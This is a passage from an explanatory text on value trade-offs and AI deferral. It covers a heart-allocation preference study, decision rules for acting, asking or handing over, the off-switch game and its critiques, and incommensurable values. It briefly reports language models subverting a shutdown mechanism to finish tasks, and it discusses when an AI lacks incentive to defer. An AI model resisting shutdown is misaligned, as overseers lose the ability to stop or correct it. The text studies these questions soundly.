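Zilberstein and colleagues used the combined method to find out how people trade off the results of a heart allocation system. Earlier projects often asked which of two patients should come first, or which patient attribute matters more. For the U.S. lung scoring system, for example, participants compared attributes such as blood type and distance. Such a comparison gives no ranges for the attributes, so the answer does not show how much of one attribute participants would trade for another.

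The new study asked participants to compare the results of whole policies. In one example, option B offered 0.7 more life years per donor than option A and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But under option B, 95 fewer patients a year would receive a transplant within a year of joining the list, and the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients would be 5.5 percentage points lower. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

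Twenty-six people completed the survey. They answered between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of 39.8. The table shows the weights the method inferred, which add up to 1 for each person.

| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share receiving a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
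| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance each heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Biologically disadvantaged patients are those who are harder to match with a donor, because of their blood type or antibodies.

To test the weights, the researchers asked each participant ten more questions, chosen at random. The weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80.0 per cent excluding the 12 answers of "too close to call". Guessing would get about half of the remaining answers right. The figure rose to 91.2 per cent when wrong predictions counted as agreement if the two options differed by no more than 0.1 in estimated value.

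The method was designed to find each person's weights to within 0.05, but that precision is only realistic if people's answers are nearly consistent. One in five clear preferences contradicted the inferred weights, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Participants may have made mistakes, or a weighted sum may not describe their preferences well.

To look for signs of the second problem, the researchers gave language models the written explanations from 13 participants. The best model predicted 79.2 per cent of the answers, compared with 82.3 per cent for the weighted sum. This difference of four answers out of 130 is too small to show that the weighted sum is better, but the explanations did not reveal a pattern that the weighted sum had missed.

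**The resulting policy.** Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise value at the average weights. They trained it on US transplant records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. The greedy policy in the table gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years. The hindsight optimum is the best allocation possible if all donor and patient arrivals are known in advance.

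| Result | Current policy | Greedy | Optimised | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
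| Miles per donor | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Value at the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of hindsight value | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy achieved 0.95 of the hindsight optimum's value, compared with 0.66 for the current policy. These ratios depend on where each scale starts. Adding 0.5 to every value would change them to 0.97 and 0.84 without changing anyone's preferences. Comparing differences avoids this problem, and by that measure the optimised policy closed 84 per cent of the gap between the current policy and the hindsight optimum.

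The greedy policy closed 77 per cent of the gap without using the participants' weights, so most of the improvement came from giving hearts to patients with larger predicted gains. The weights mainly improved access for disadvantaged patients. Both policies choose patients using predicted life years, and the simulation also uses predictions to score the policies, so prediction errors could make both look better than they are.

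The average weights may not match those of any participant. For biologically disadvantaged patients, the standard deviation of the weights is larger than their average. Since no weight can be negative, at least one person must have given this outcome a weight of about a third, more than three times the average.

Averaging maximises the total value across participants if a unit of value counts equally for each of them. It doesn't show how much any one person loses, as the nurses did when averaging led the clinic to plan A. The result can also depend on how the researchers scale each person's weights before averaging, a problem similar to the one with units of regret.

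The disagreement probably matters little for the choice between the optimised policy and the current one, because the optimised policy is better on every outcome except distance. On the scales used in the study, someone who cared only about life years and distance would prefer the current policy only if they gave distance more than about 2.7 times as much weight as life years. The disagreement matters more for deciding which new policy to adopt, because policies optimised for different participants' weights could differ. Training a policy for each participant and measuring how far the shared policy falls short of it would show who loses most from averaging.

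**Who took part.** The researchers sent the survey to members of academic communities, not to a representative sample of patients or the public. Of the 26 participants, 14 had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger and 15 lived in the Northeast of the United States. The researchers excluded another 22 people who quit the survey after an average of 8.3 questions. The results may therefore be missing the people who found the trade-offs hardest.

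Even if the 26 participants had been a random sample of the public, their average weights would be imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average weight on biologically disadvantaged patients, for example, would be roughly 0.04 to 0.16. The study shows that people can answer enough questions to produce a usable set of weights, but its averages are not a reliable estimate of what the public or transplant patients want.

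## Deciding whether to act, ask or hand over

The clinic's director may be away, busy or tired of questions, so the AI has to judge whether asking is worth the trouble. It can choose a plan now, ask first, hand the whole decision to the director, or keep the current arrangement.

### Four deferral rules

The strictest rule lets the AI act only if one option is best throughout the feasible set W:

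act on x if V(x; w) ≥ V(y; w) for every option y and every w in W.

None of the clinic's plans meets this condition, so the AI would have to ask. This would be true even if the range ran only from 0.49 to 0.51, where plan A scores at most 0.6 points below the best plan.

A more tolerant rule lets the AI act if some option's worst regret is no higher than a threshold τ:

act if min over x of [max R(x; w) over w in W] ≤ τ.

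Plan D's worst regret is 21 points, so the AI would run it with a threshold of 25 but ask with a threshold of 20.

The AI can also compare the expected gain from an answer with the cost c of getting it. If the answer would reveal w exactly, the AI acts when

E[max over x of V(x; w)] − max over x of E[V(x; w)] ≤ c.

The left side is the *value of information*. Its first term is the average value when the AI learns w before choosing, and its second is the average value when the AI has to choose without knowing w. Both averages require a prior over w.

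The last rule keeps the status quo s unless another option dominates it:

switch from s to x only if V(x; w) ≥ V(s; w) for every w in W, and V(x; w) > V(s; w) for some w.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed this rule, known as *inertia*, in the 1980s for people whose beliefs form a set of probabilities. If the clinic were running plan E, the AI would switch to D. It would keep any of the other four plans. Two clinics with identical evidence could therefore keep running different plans, A and B, simply because they started with them. The AI would even keep C because of its one-point lead over D at w = 0.7, unless the rule allowed a small tolerance.

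### What an answer is worth

If the director could state w exactly, the AI could always run the best plan. The table shows how much this would improve the quantity each decision rule optimizes, using a uniform prior for the average.

| Decision rule | Without an answer | With an answer | Improvement | Ask at a cost of 5? | Ask at a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | 59.5 | 65.3 | 5.8 | Yes | No |
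| Minimax regret | 21 | 0 | 21 | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | 50 | 53.8 | 3.8 | No | No |

Minimax regret counts the points lost by asking as regret. An AI that gives up c points to ask and then picks the best plan ends up exactly c points behind, so it asks whenever c is below 21. This rule can make the AI ask even when asking leaves it worse off on average. Under the uniform prior, D falls only 8.8 points short on average, so an AI that gives up 10 points to ask does 1.2 points worse on average than if it had simply chosen D.

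Maximin gives the weakest reason to ask, because it counts only the least helpful answer.

The AI can ask just whether w is above 0.5, because learning that is worth 5.6 points on average, nearly as much as learning the exact value of w.

The result also depends on the unit of the cost. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that a utility function learned from comparisons has no absolute scale, so the cost of communication has to be set relative to it. If the director would otherwise spend the time on appointments worth 5 points of patients treated, the cost of asking is 5(1 − w), which is 4 points at w = 0.2 and 1.5 at w = 0.7. Maximin now favours asking, because the guaranteed value after subtracting this cost is 51.5.

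### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) presents the standard argument that uncertainty about values gives a machine reason to defer. In its model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and let the person either allow it or press the off switch.

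A rational person allows the action when U is at least 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is the value of information for a choice between two options. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever U could be either positive or negative. The argument works only because the person's decision depends on U. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth an average of the values of acting and switching off, which is never more than the higher of the two.

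Suppose the clinic is running plan A and the AI is considering a switch to B. The switch is worth 190w − 100 points, which ranges from −62 to 33. Under the uniform prior, switching would lose 14.5 points on average, so the AI would keep A if it decided alone. A director who knows w would approve the switch only if w is above 0.526, and leaving the decision to that director gains 5.7 points on average compared with keeping A.

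**A fallible person.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who sometimes choose wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choice follows U closely. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random. In the paper's example of a bad case, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

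If the clinic's director picked the wrong plan with probability e, whatever was at stake, handing over the choice between A and B would gain

5.7(1 − e) − 20.2e

points on average. This is negative once e exceeds 22 per cent. Asking is safer than handing over here. An AI that knew the error rate and kept the final choice could ignore such an unreliable answer, and would lose only the cost of the question.

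In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible.

### Where the argument fails

The game assumes that the robot has a prior, that the person knows more than the robot about U, and that waiting has no downside. Later work examines what happens without these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds a chance that the person is irrational, meaning someone who always picks the worse option. Benavoli and colleagues consider this unrealistic and instead model people who choose at random between options they can hardly tell apart. They find that an AI with no uncertainty should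 never defer to such a person. In 1,000 simulations, an AI that learned a single best estimate of the person's utility from 30 comparisons never deferred, while versions that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

The case for deferring is weaker still if every message carries a penalty. Benavoli and colleagues show that an AI that is certain of the person's utility then won't defer even to a perfectly rational person.

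*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain to learn the person's actual preferences. The clinic example illustrates the first reason, because an AI that uses maximin with lotteries over the clinic's plans has no reason to ask.

The person may also lack information that the AI has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an AI that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

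| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair do better if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst result is −1, and waits only with code for version 2.0. This raises the average to 1.75, even though the person is perfectly rational.

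Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. An AI that can tell the person everything it has observed avoids this problem, because it can then leave the decision to them. The clinic's AI should therefore show the director the plans' scores when it hands over the choice, since the director may know w but not what each plan would achieve.

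All these results concern an agent built to maximise a person's utility, and trained language models may not be such agents. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which leading models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### Language-model agents that decide when to ask

Several 2026 studies apply the value of information to agents built on language models. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model assign probabilities to what the user might want and simulate the answers to each possible question. The agent asks the question with the highest expected gain if that gain outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts.

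They tested this rule on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping with incomplete requests. They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when necessary, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average reward, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions, on a mixture of two guessing games: identifying an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, worth 10.

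| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The rule usefully takes the stakes into account. With the same penalty per question, the agent asked more questions about diseases than about animals. But at the highest penalty it did worse than an agent that asked nothing. With accurate probabilities this shouldn't happen on average, so the model probably overestimated how useful the answers would be. Dong and colleagues did find its probabilities less reliable for diagnosis than for animals.

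Confidence thresholds have a similar weakness. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps taken so far.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called REVOIR that also considers what it could learn by acting and being corrected. In one test, agents prepared meals for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always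 asked.

In a second test, agents answered ambiguous factual questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. Standard reasoning models asked fewer questions when they had more time to reason, apparently because they used the time to improve their answers rather than to consider whether to ask. Language models played the users in both tests, so the results don't show how real people would respond to the questions.

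### One person, many agents

A question that is worthwhile for one agent may delay a more important question from another. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which it can look for in existing records or request from the person. An agent that has finished its other work and is waiting for a reply should keep searching while

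q(h + d/a) > s,

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds, h is the cost of the person's answer, d is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that the person is available in a given period, and s is the cost of a search.

In one setting, q is 0.24, h is 0.5, d is 1 and a is 0.25. To an agent working alone, a search is worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, which is less than its cost of 1.5. With four agents, searching can still be worthwhile, because a successful search frees the person to answer another agent. In a test where language models made purchasing decisions, a policy that took this into account made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per group of four tasks, while a policy that ignored it made no searches and asked 4.0 questions. The first policy's costs were 11 per cent lower on average, although the ten trials varied widely. The mathematical model predicted a 9 per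 cent reduction.

The right order for answering questions also depends on all the tasks that are waiting. Suppose an urgent task and a less urgent one both need an answer from the person, but the urgent task's answer is probably in the records too. If no other tasks are waiting, the person should answer the urgent one first. But if a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should start with the less urgent one. The urgent task's agent can search the records in the meantime, and if it finds the answer, the person can go straight to the third task.

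Across 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the coordinated policy came within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible cost on average. It cost 18 per cent less than always asking and 29 per cent less than searching once before asking. The simulations assume that the person's answers are always correct and that the agents have the correct probabilities of finding the information and reaching the person.

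### Deciding without probabilities

Most of these methods need probabilities. An AI that has only the feasible set can calculate the gain from asking at each weight, but not the average gain. If it is about to run plan D, an exact answer would be worth 18 points at w = 0.2, nothing at w = 0.52 and 21 points at w = 0.7. If asking takes 5 points off the result, it is better than running D at both ends of the range and worse in the middle, so neither option dominates.

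The same is true of any E-admissible plan, because each is best at some weight and an answer can't improve on it there. Plan C, however, falls at least 3.85 points short of the best plan at every weight, so asking dominates running C if the question lowers the score by less than that.

Benavoli and colleagues find the same indecision when a person has several utility functions. If the person is rational and the AI is uncertain, deferring is never dominated, but the AI may have no reason to prefer it to acting. They expect greater uncertainty to lead to more deferral but don't prove that it does.

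The AI needs a rule for handling the range of possible gains, which for D runs from 0 to 21. Minimax regret uses the top of the range. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) takes the opposite approach, in which the AI asks only if a lower bound on the gain exceeds the charge for asking. In the paper's experiments, an agent learning simple navigation tasks could buy advice from a small language model. On one task, the method earned slightly more than never asking. It made about 80 requests, compared with 3,400 for always asking. Always asking did worse than never asking because bad advice kept overriding what the agent had learned.

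There was no clear benefit on a second task. Making the same number of requests early in each attempt worked about as well, so the advantage came from asking rarely, not from asking at the right moments. When Shihab and colleagues used a lower bound with a formal guarantee, it was so conservative that the agent never asked. The clinic's AI would have the same problem. If it is about to run D, the lowest possible gain from an answer is 0, so it would never ask for one.

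### How deferral goes wrong

An AI that asks constantly is easy to detect from a record of past answers, because most of them will not have changed its choice. Constant asking is a particular problem when people are hard to reach. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, always asking incurred 31 per cent more cost than the best policy on average, and 60 per cent more when the person was available only a quarter of the time. A threshold on regret or a penalty for each question reduces the problem.

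A second failure is to treat a harmful status quo as neutral. The off-switch game gives switching off a value of 0, which is harmless as a choice of scale but makes it easy to forget that doing nothing has consequences. Suppose last year's plan could stay in force until someone approves a new one. Plan D is 10 points better than last year's plan at every weight, so each week of waiting loses 10 points for that week, whatever the director answers. The AI should score the status quo like any other option and report its worst regret. If the clinic were running B, waiting would leave B in place despite its worst regret of 62.

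Waiting can also close off options. Suppose plan A requires the clinic to hire staff by Friday, and the director can't answer until Monday. The AI would then know w but could no longer choose A. The average gain from the answer falls from 5.8 points to 0.4, and waiting reduces the worst regret only from 21 to 18. Maximin doesn't reflect this loss, because the AI can guarantee 53.8 without A. The AI can check for this problem by comparing the options available when it asks with those that will remain when the answer arrives. Each request should include a deadline and the action the AI will take if nobody replies.

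Handing over a decision doesn't help if the person knows no more than the AI. Signs of this are that the person approves almost everything, including proposals with deliberate errors, or that their corrections don't improve results. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow AI advice least when it would help most. He concludes that people who recognise this limitation should commit in advance to deferring to the AI.

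That argument is stronger for predictions than for values. The AI may be better than the director at forecasting how many patients a plan will treat, but the weight on fairness is supposed to come from the director. The AI can therefore rely on its own forecast and ask only about the trade-off. Some people have no settled answer even to that, and Benavoli and colleagues describe the inconsistent replies they give when forced to choose. Such replies would weaken the AI's reason to defer.

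### Acting in ways that can be undone

While it waits, the AI can often do work that doesn't depend on the answer, as agents do in the model by Wang and colleagues. This can be a reason to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the agent works. In one example, the chance that the person had to answer under the best policy rose from 50 to 75 per cent when a single unit of such work was added. The clinic's AI could send its question early and prepare the parts of the schedule that all five plans share.

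It could also start a plan provisionally. Suppose the plan will run for 52 weeks and the director can answer after four. The AI could run D for those four weeks and then switch to the best plan. If switching is free, the worst regret averaged over the year is

21 × 4/52 = 1.6 points,

compared with 21 for committing to D. Keeping last year's plan for the four weeks would give 2.4 points. Any cost of switching adds to these figures, so a provisional plan makes sense only if that cost is small and the four weeks do no lasting harm. If patients who miss an appointment during the trial become seriously ill, a later change of plan won't undo that.

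Acting first can also replace a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculate the value of an action that the user can correct as

immediate value + expected value after a correction − cost of the correction.

If corrections take little effort, acting first and being corrected can be more valuable than asking first. But the simulated users corrected any answer that didn't meet their needs, whereas a busy director might not notice that a plan was unfair. The AI shouldn't treat silence as approval unless the director has seen the results.

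A provisional plan can also become permanent by accident. Once D is running, it is the status quo, and under inertia the AI would keep it because no other plan dominates it. The clinic can prevent this by setting a review date before the trial starts and comparing all available plans again on that date, without favoring the one already running.

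## When the person has no settled trade-off, and choices come one after another

Asking the clinic's director for a weight makes sense only if the director has one. The director may know exactly what plans A and B would do, think about them for a week, and still find neither better. If more questions don't change that, the AI has to act without narrowing the range of weights, possibly many times.

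### Neither better nor equal

It is tempting to treat such a pair as a tie. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued against this with the example of someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would beat the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the general form of this *small-improvement argument*:

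1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

Two options are *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The argument is older than Raz's example. R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

A range of weights produces the same pattern. Plans A and B from earlier stay unranked when A gains one point of fairness. A has to gain just over 47 points before it beats B even at w = 0.7.

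Philosophers disagree about what explains the pattern. Some think A is better, B is better, or the two are equal, but we don't know which. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is vague, like "bald". More facts about the plans won't settle whether A is better than B, just as counting hairs won't settle whether a borderline man is bald. On this view, it is neither true nor false that A is better, whereas it would be false if the plans were incommensurable.

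Broome argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His argument relies on a principle that several philosophers have challenged with counterexamples. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, also doubts the argument, and adds vagueness to a formal model that still allows incommensurable options.

Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but thinks the options can still be compared. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that philosophers have used "incommensurability" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". She proposes a fourth relation, *parity*, alongside better, worse and equal. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, may be on a par in creativity. To show that they are comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, starting with Michelangelo and ending with one who is clearly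 less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. If one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", much as the paradox of the heap relies on the vagueness of "heap".

Isaac Levi, who defended E-admissibility, started from cases where a person's own values conflict and the person has no grounds yet for resolving the conflict. Levi treated a way of weighing those values as permissible if the person hasn't ruled it out, and an option is E-admissible if it is best under at least one permissible weighting. Most of the debate about Levi's rule concerns probabilities, but *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* also applies it to convex sets of utilities, and the clinic has such a set.

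### What each view implies for priors and questions

If the director has a true weight but doesn't know it, a prior is a probability distribution over something real, and the earlier calculations of what an answer is worth make sense.

If the trade-off is vague, a uniform prior still gives plan A a 65 per cent chance of being better than plan B, but there may be no fact about which plan is better. The director can still set a weight, such as 0.5 for this year, much as a law sets an age of adulthood. The AI should record that weight as a decision rather than a discovery about the director's values, and check before applying it to a different problem. The ends of the range will be vague too. If 0.7 is acceptable, 0.71 probably is as well, so the AI should test whether a slightly wider range changes its choice.

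If the plans are incommensurable or on a par, the range contains the weights that the director could reasonably adopt. Rabinowicz suggests that one option is better when reason requires us to prefer it, and that two are on a par when reason permits us to prefer either. Averaging over the permissible weights gives each weight an influence that nothing about the director justifies.

Asking the director for a number would produce an arbitrary answer, but asking them to choose a plan can still be worthwhile. Chang argues that when the reasons we are given don't settle a choice, we can commit to one option and so create a reason to stick with it. The AI should then ask which plan the director wants to commit to, because a more accurate estimate of their past preferences can't replace that commitment.

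Some people will refuse to say how they would trade one value against another. Raz describes the indignation people feel when someone offers them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He holds that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being capable of companionship. An AI that recorded such a refusal as an extremely high weight on companionship would misread it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore recommends reward learning only for narrow tasks and contexts in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

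### Can an AI recognise a hard choice?

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents designed to optimise several objectives can't identify incommensurable options. An agent that uses a weighted sum gives every option a number, so any two options come out as better, worse or equal. An agent that looks for the Pareto front doesn't identify incommensurable options either, because the front can also contain plans that the director ranks, such as D and E, and pairs of equally good plans.

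According to Wang, it doesn't help to measure how undecided a trained agent is. An agent may give two actions nearly equal probabilities because they are equally good or because it lacks information.

Wang describes three consequences for alignment:

- Experts might all agree, with complete certainty, that no single set of weights is correct. An agent that needs one set couldn't follow them, even though there would be no disagreement or uncertainty left to resolve.
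- People may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. We would worry about a student who found that choice easy.
- Data about choices become unreliable. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference while deciding. The recorded choice is the same in each case.

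Testing how directors respond when one plan improves might separate some of these cases. Suppose one director has a settled weight of 0.526, which makes A and B equal, and chooses with the random noise assumed in the earlier example. If A's fairness score rises by 40 points, this director would pick A about 89 per cent of the time. A director who accepts every weight from 0.2 to 0.7 would still have no preference, and might pick A only half the time. But the test depends on how people choose when they have no preference. If the second director always took whichever plan had just improved, they would appear to have a settled weight.

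Letting people answer that neither option is better would be simpler, but Wang doubts that most people could distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty without philosophical training. Asking them to compare A with B, and then an improved A with B, doesn't require them to understand incommensurability. Their answers can rule out exact indifference, but can't show whether a director has no settled trade-off or is unsure what it is.

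Wang suggests giving an agent an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights and letting it prefer an option only when every model ranks that option higher. If the rankings differ, the agent would treat the choice as hard. In the clinic, two models would be enough, one with w = 0.2 and one with w = 0.7. Both rank D above E, but they rank A and B differently.

Wang's ensemble applies the dominance test described earlier to a short list of weights. His argument therefore works against agents that keep one set of weights or have no information about weights at all. A computer carries out the dominance test by solving optimisation problems, so the argument doesn't show that optimisation itself is the obstacle. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, which assumes that a correct set of weights exists somewhere in a range. For weighted sums, the two approaches give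 the same comparisons between pairs of plans. They differ in what the agent should do next, because searching for the correct weights makes sense only if they exist.

The set-based test has two weaknesses of its own. First, it gives the same result for A and B whether the director hasn't answered yet, can't decide, or shares the decision with people who disagree, so the AI has to record the reason separately. Second, it almost never finds a tie. Each plan's value is a straight line in w, so two plans with equal value at both 0.2 and 0.7 have equal value at every weight. A director who was truly indifferent between two plans with different lines would therefore look undecided.

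After recognising a hard choice, an AI still has to resolve it. For Wang, that means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, which would require the AI to revise its own objectives. Current agents can't do this the way people do, and letting them do it could make them harder to control and understand. Chang would have the machine stop and wait for a person, but that is impractical for a self-driving car, which may face many such choices on one journey. Wang accepts an arbitrary pick for a choice like Lisbon or Barcelona, though not always for more serious ones. An AI that makes many such picks also has to make sure they fit together.

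### Swapping into a loss

Suppose the AI freely swaps between unranked plans. The clinic is running plan A, and someone proposes B. B isn't worse, so the AI accepts. Later, someone proposes A-minus, which scores 8 on fairness and 98 on patients treated. A-minus isn't worse than B, so the AI accepts again.

| Plan | Fairness | Patients treated | Value at w = 0.2 | Value at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
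| A | 10 | 100 | 82 | 37 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| A-minus | 8 | 98 | 80 | 35 |

The clinic has ended up 2 points worse off at every weight. If someone now offers to restore plan A for a fee worth 1 point, the AI should accept, which leaves the clinic with plan A again but 1 point less than it started with. The cycle can then repeat. An AI that tossed a coin at each of the first two offers would have a one in four chance of ending with A-minus.

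An AI that used maximin, minimax regret or central weights would keep A when B was the only alternative. An AI that followed inertia would too, since B doesn't dominate A. The danger arises when an AI rules out dominated options and then treats any that remain as acceptable.

Some philosophers reply that constant switching defeats the purpose of the options. People get more from a career when they commit to it, and a clinic's patients and staff suffer when its plan keeps changing. This is a good reason to include the losses from switching in the scores, but it doesn't help when those losses are small.

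Another reply is to choose a whole plan at the start. The AI sees that the offers can end with A, B or A-minus. It rules out A-minus because A dominates it, chooses A or B, and sticks to that choice. This works only if the AI knows which offers are coming.

Broome's reply requires the AI to remember its past choices rather than foresee later ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome holds that someone who chooses law over music has also chosen law over any worse musical career. The AI can apply this by listing the plans it has passed up and refusing any plan that one of them dominates. If it gave up A for B, it would refuse A-minus. Broome allows people to change their minds if they disown the earlier choice. In the clinic, the director should decide whether to disown a choice, since an AI that could disown its own choices would have no protection against the cycle.

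Broome's rule leaves the AI more freedom than settling on a single weight would. Choosing B over A requires a weight w of at least 0.526, and refusing A-minus is consistent with such a weight. But if plan C becomes available next, the AI may switch to it, because neither A nor B dominates C. Choosing C over B requires w ≤ 0.5, so no single weight fits both that choice and the earlier choice of B over A.

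This freedom can leave the AI with a plan that is worse than a mixture of the plans it gave up. Running A for half the year and B for the other half would average 55 on fairness and 50 on patients treated, while C scores 50 on each.

A stricter rule would require all the AI's choices to be best at the same feasible weight. After choosing B over A, the AI would keep only the weights from 0.526 to 0.7, and would refuse C. Over enough choices, this rule settles on a weight, but an arbitrary first choice determines which one. If a coin toss had kept the clinic on A, the AI would have kept the weights from 0.2 to 0.526 instead. The AI should therefore store its own picks separately from the director's answers, because the picks can help it avoid losses but are not evidence of how much fairness matters to anyone.

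### Two proposals that help only together

Refusing every change that isn't better at all feasible weights prevents the losing swaps, but it can also waste a certain gain. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, and concerns probabilities. Suppose a person puts the chance of rain tomorrow somewhere between 10 and 80 per cent. They will receive two offers, one straight after the other:

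- The dry bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains.
- The rain bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. But the expected value of the dry bet ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of the rain bet from −$7.50 to $10. A rule that permits either answer whenever the range includes zero therefore permits the person to refuse both bets. Anyone with a single probability of rain would take at least one, since the dry bet is attractive when that probability is below 60 per cent and the rain bet when it is above 40 per cent. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has precise probabilities.

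The same arithmetic applies to weights. Suppose a "patients proposal" would add 15 points to patients treated and take 10 from fairness, while a "fairness proposal" would add 15 to fairness and take 10 from patients treated. At weight w, the patients proposal is worth 15 − 25w, which runs from 10 to −2.5, and the fairness proposal is worth 25w − 10, which runs from −5 to 7.5. Under inertia, an AI that judged them one at a time would refuse both, even though together they would add 5 points to each score.

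Elga considers several ways to keep a range and avoid this result, and rejects them all. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range. Elga objects that if the evidence doesn't justify an exact probability, it would be strange for it to justify exact betting odds. The objection is at least as strong against central weights, because the midpoint also depends on whether the analyst writes the trade-off as a weight or as a ratio.

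Another suggestion is that each choice narrows the range, so someone who refuses the dry bet must then put the chance of rain at 60 per cent or more. Elga answers that choosing to wear a raincoat is not evidence that it will rain. This objection is weaker for value weights, because a director with no settled trade-off has nothing for a choice to misrepresent, whereas there is a fact about tomorrow's weather. By turning down the patients proposal, the director may come to give fairness more weight. The AI can't make that change on the director's behalf by choosing arbitrarily.

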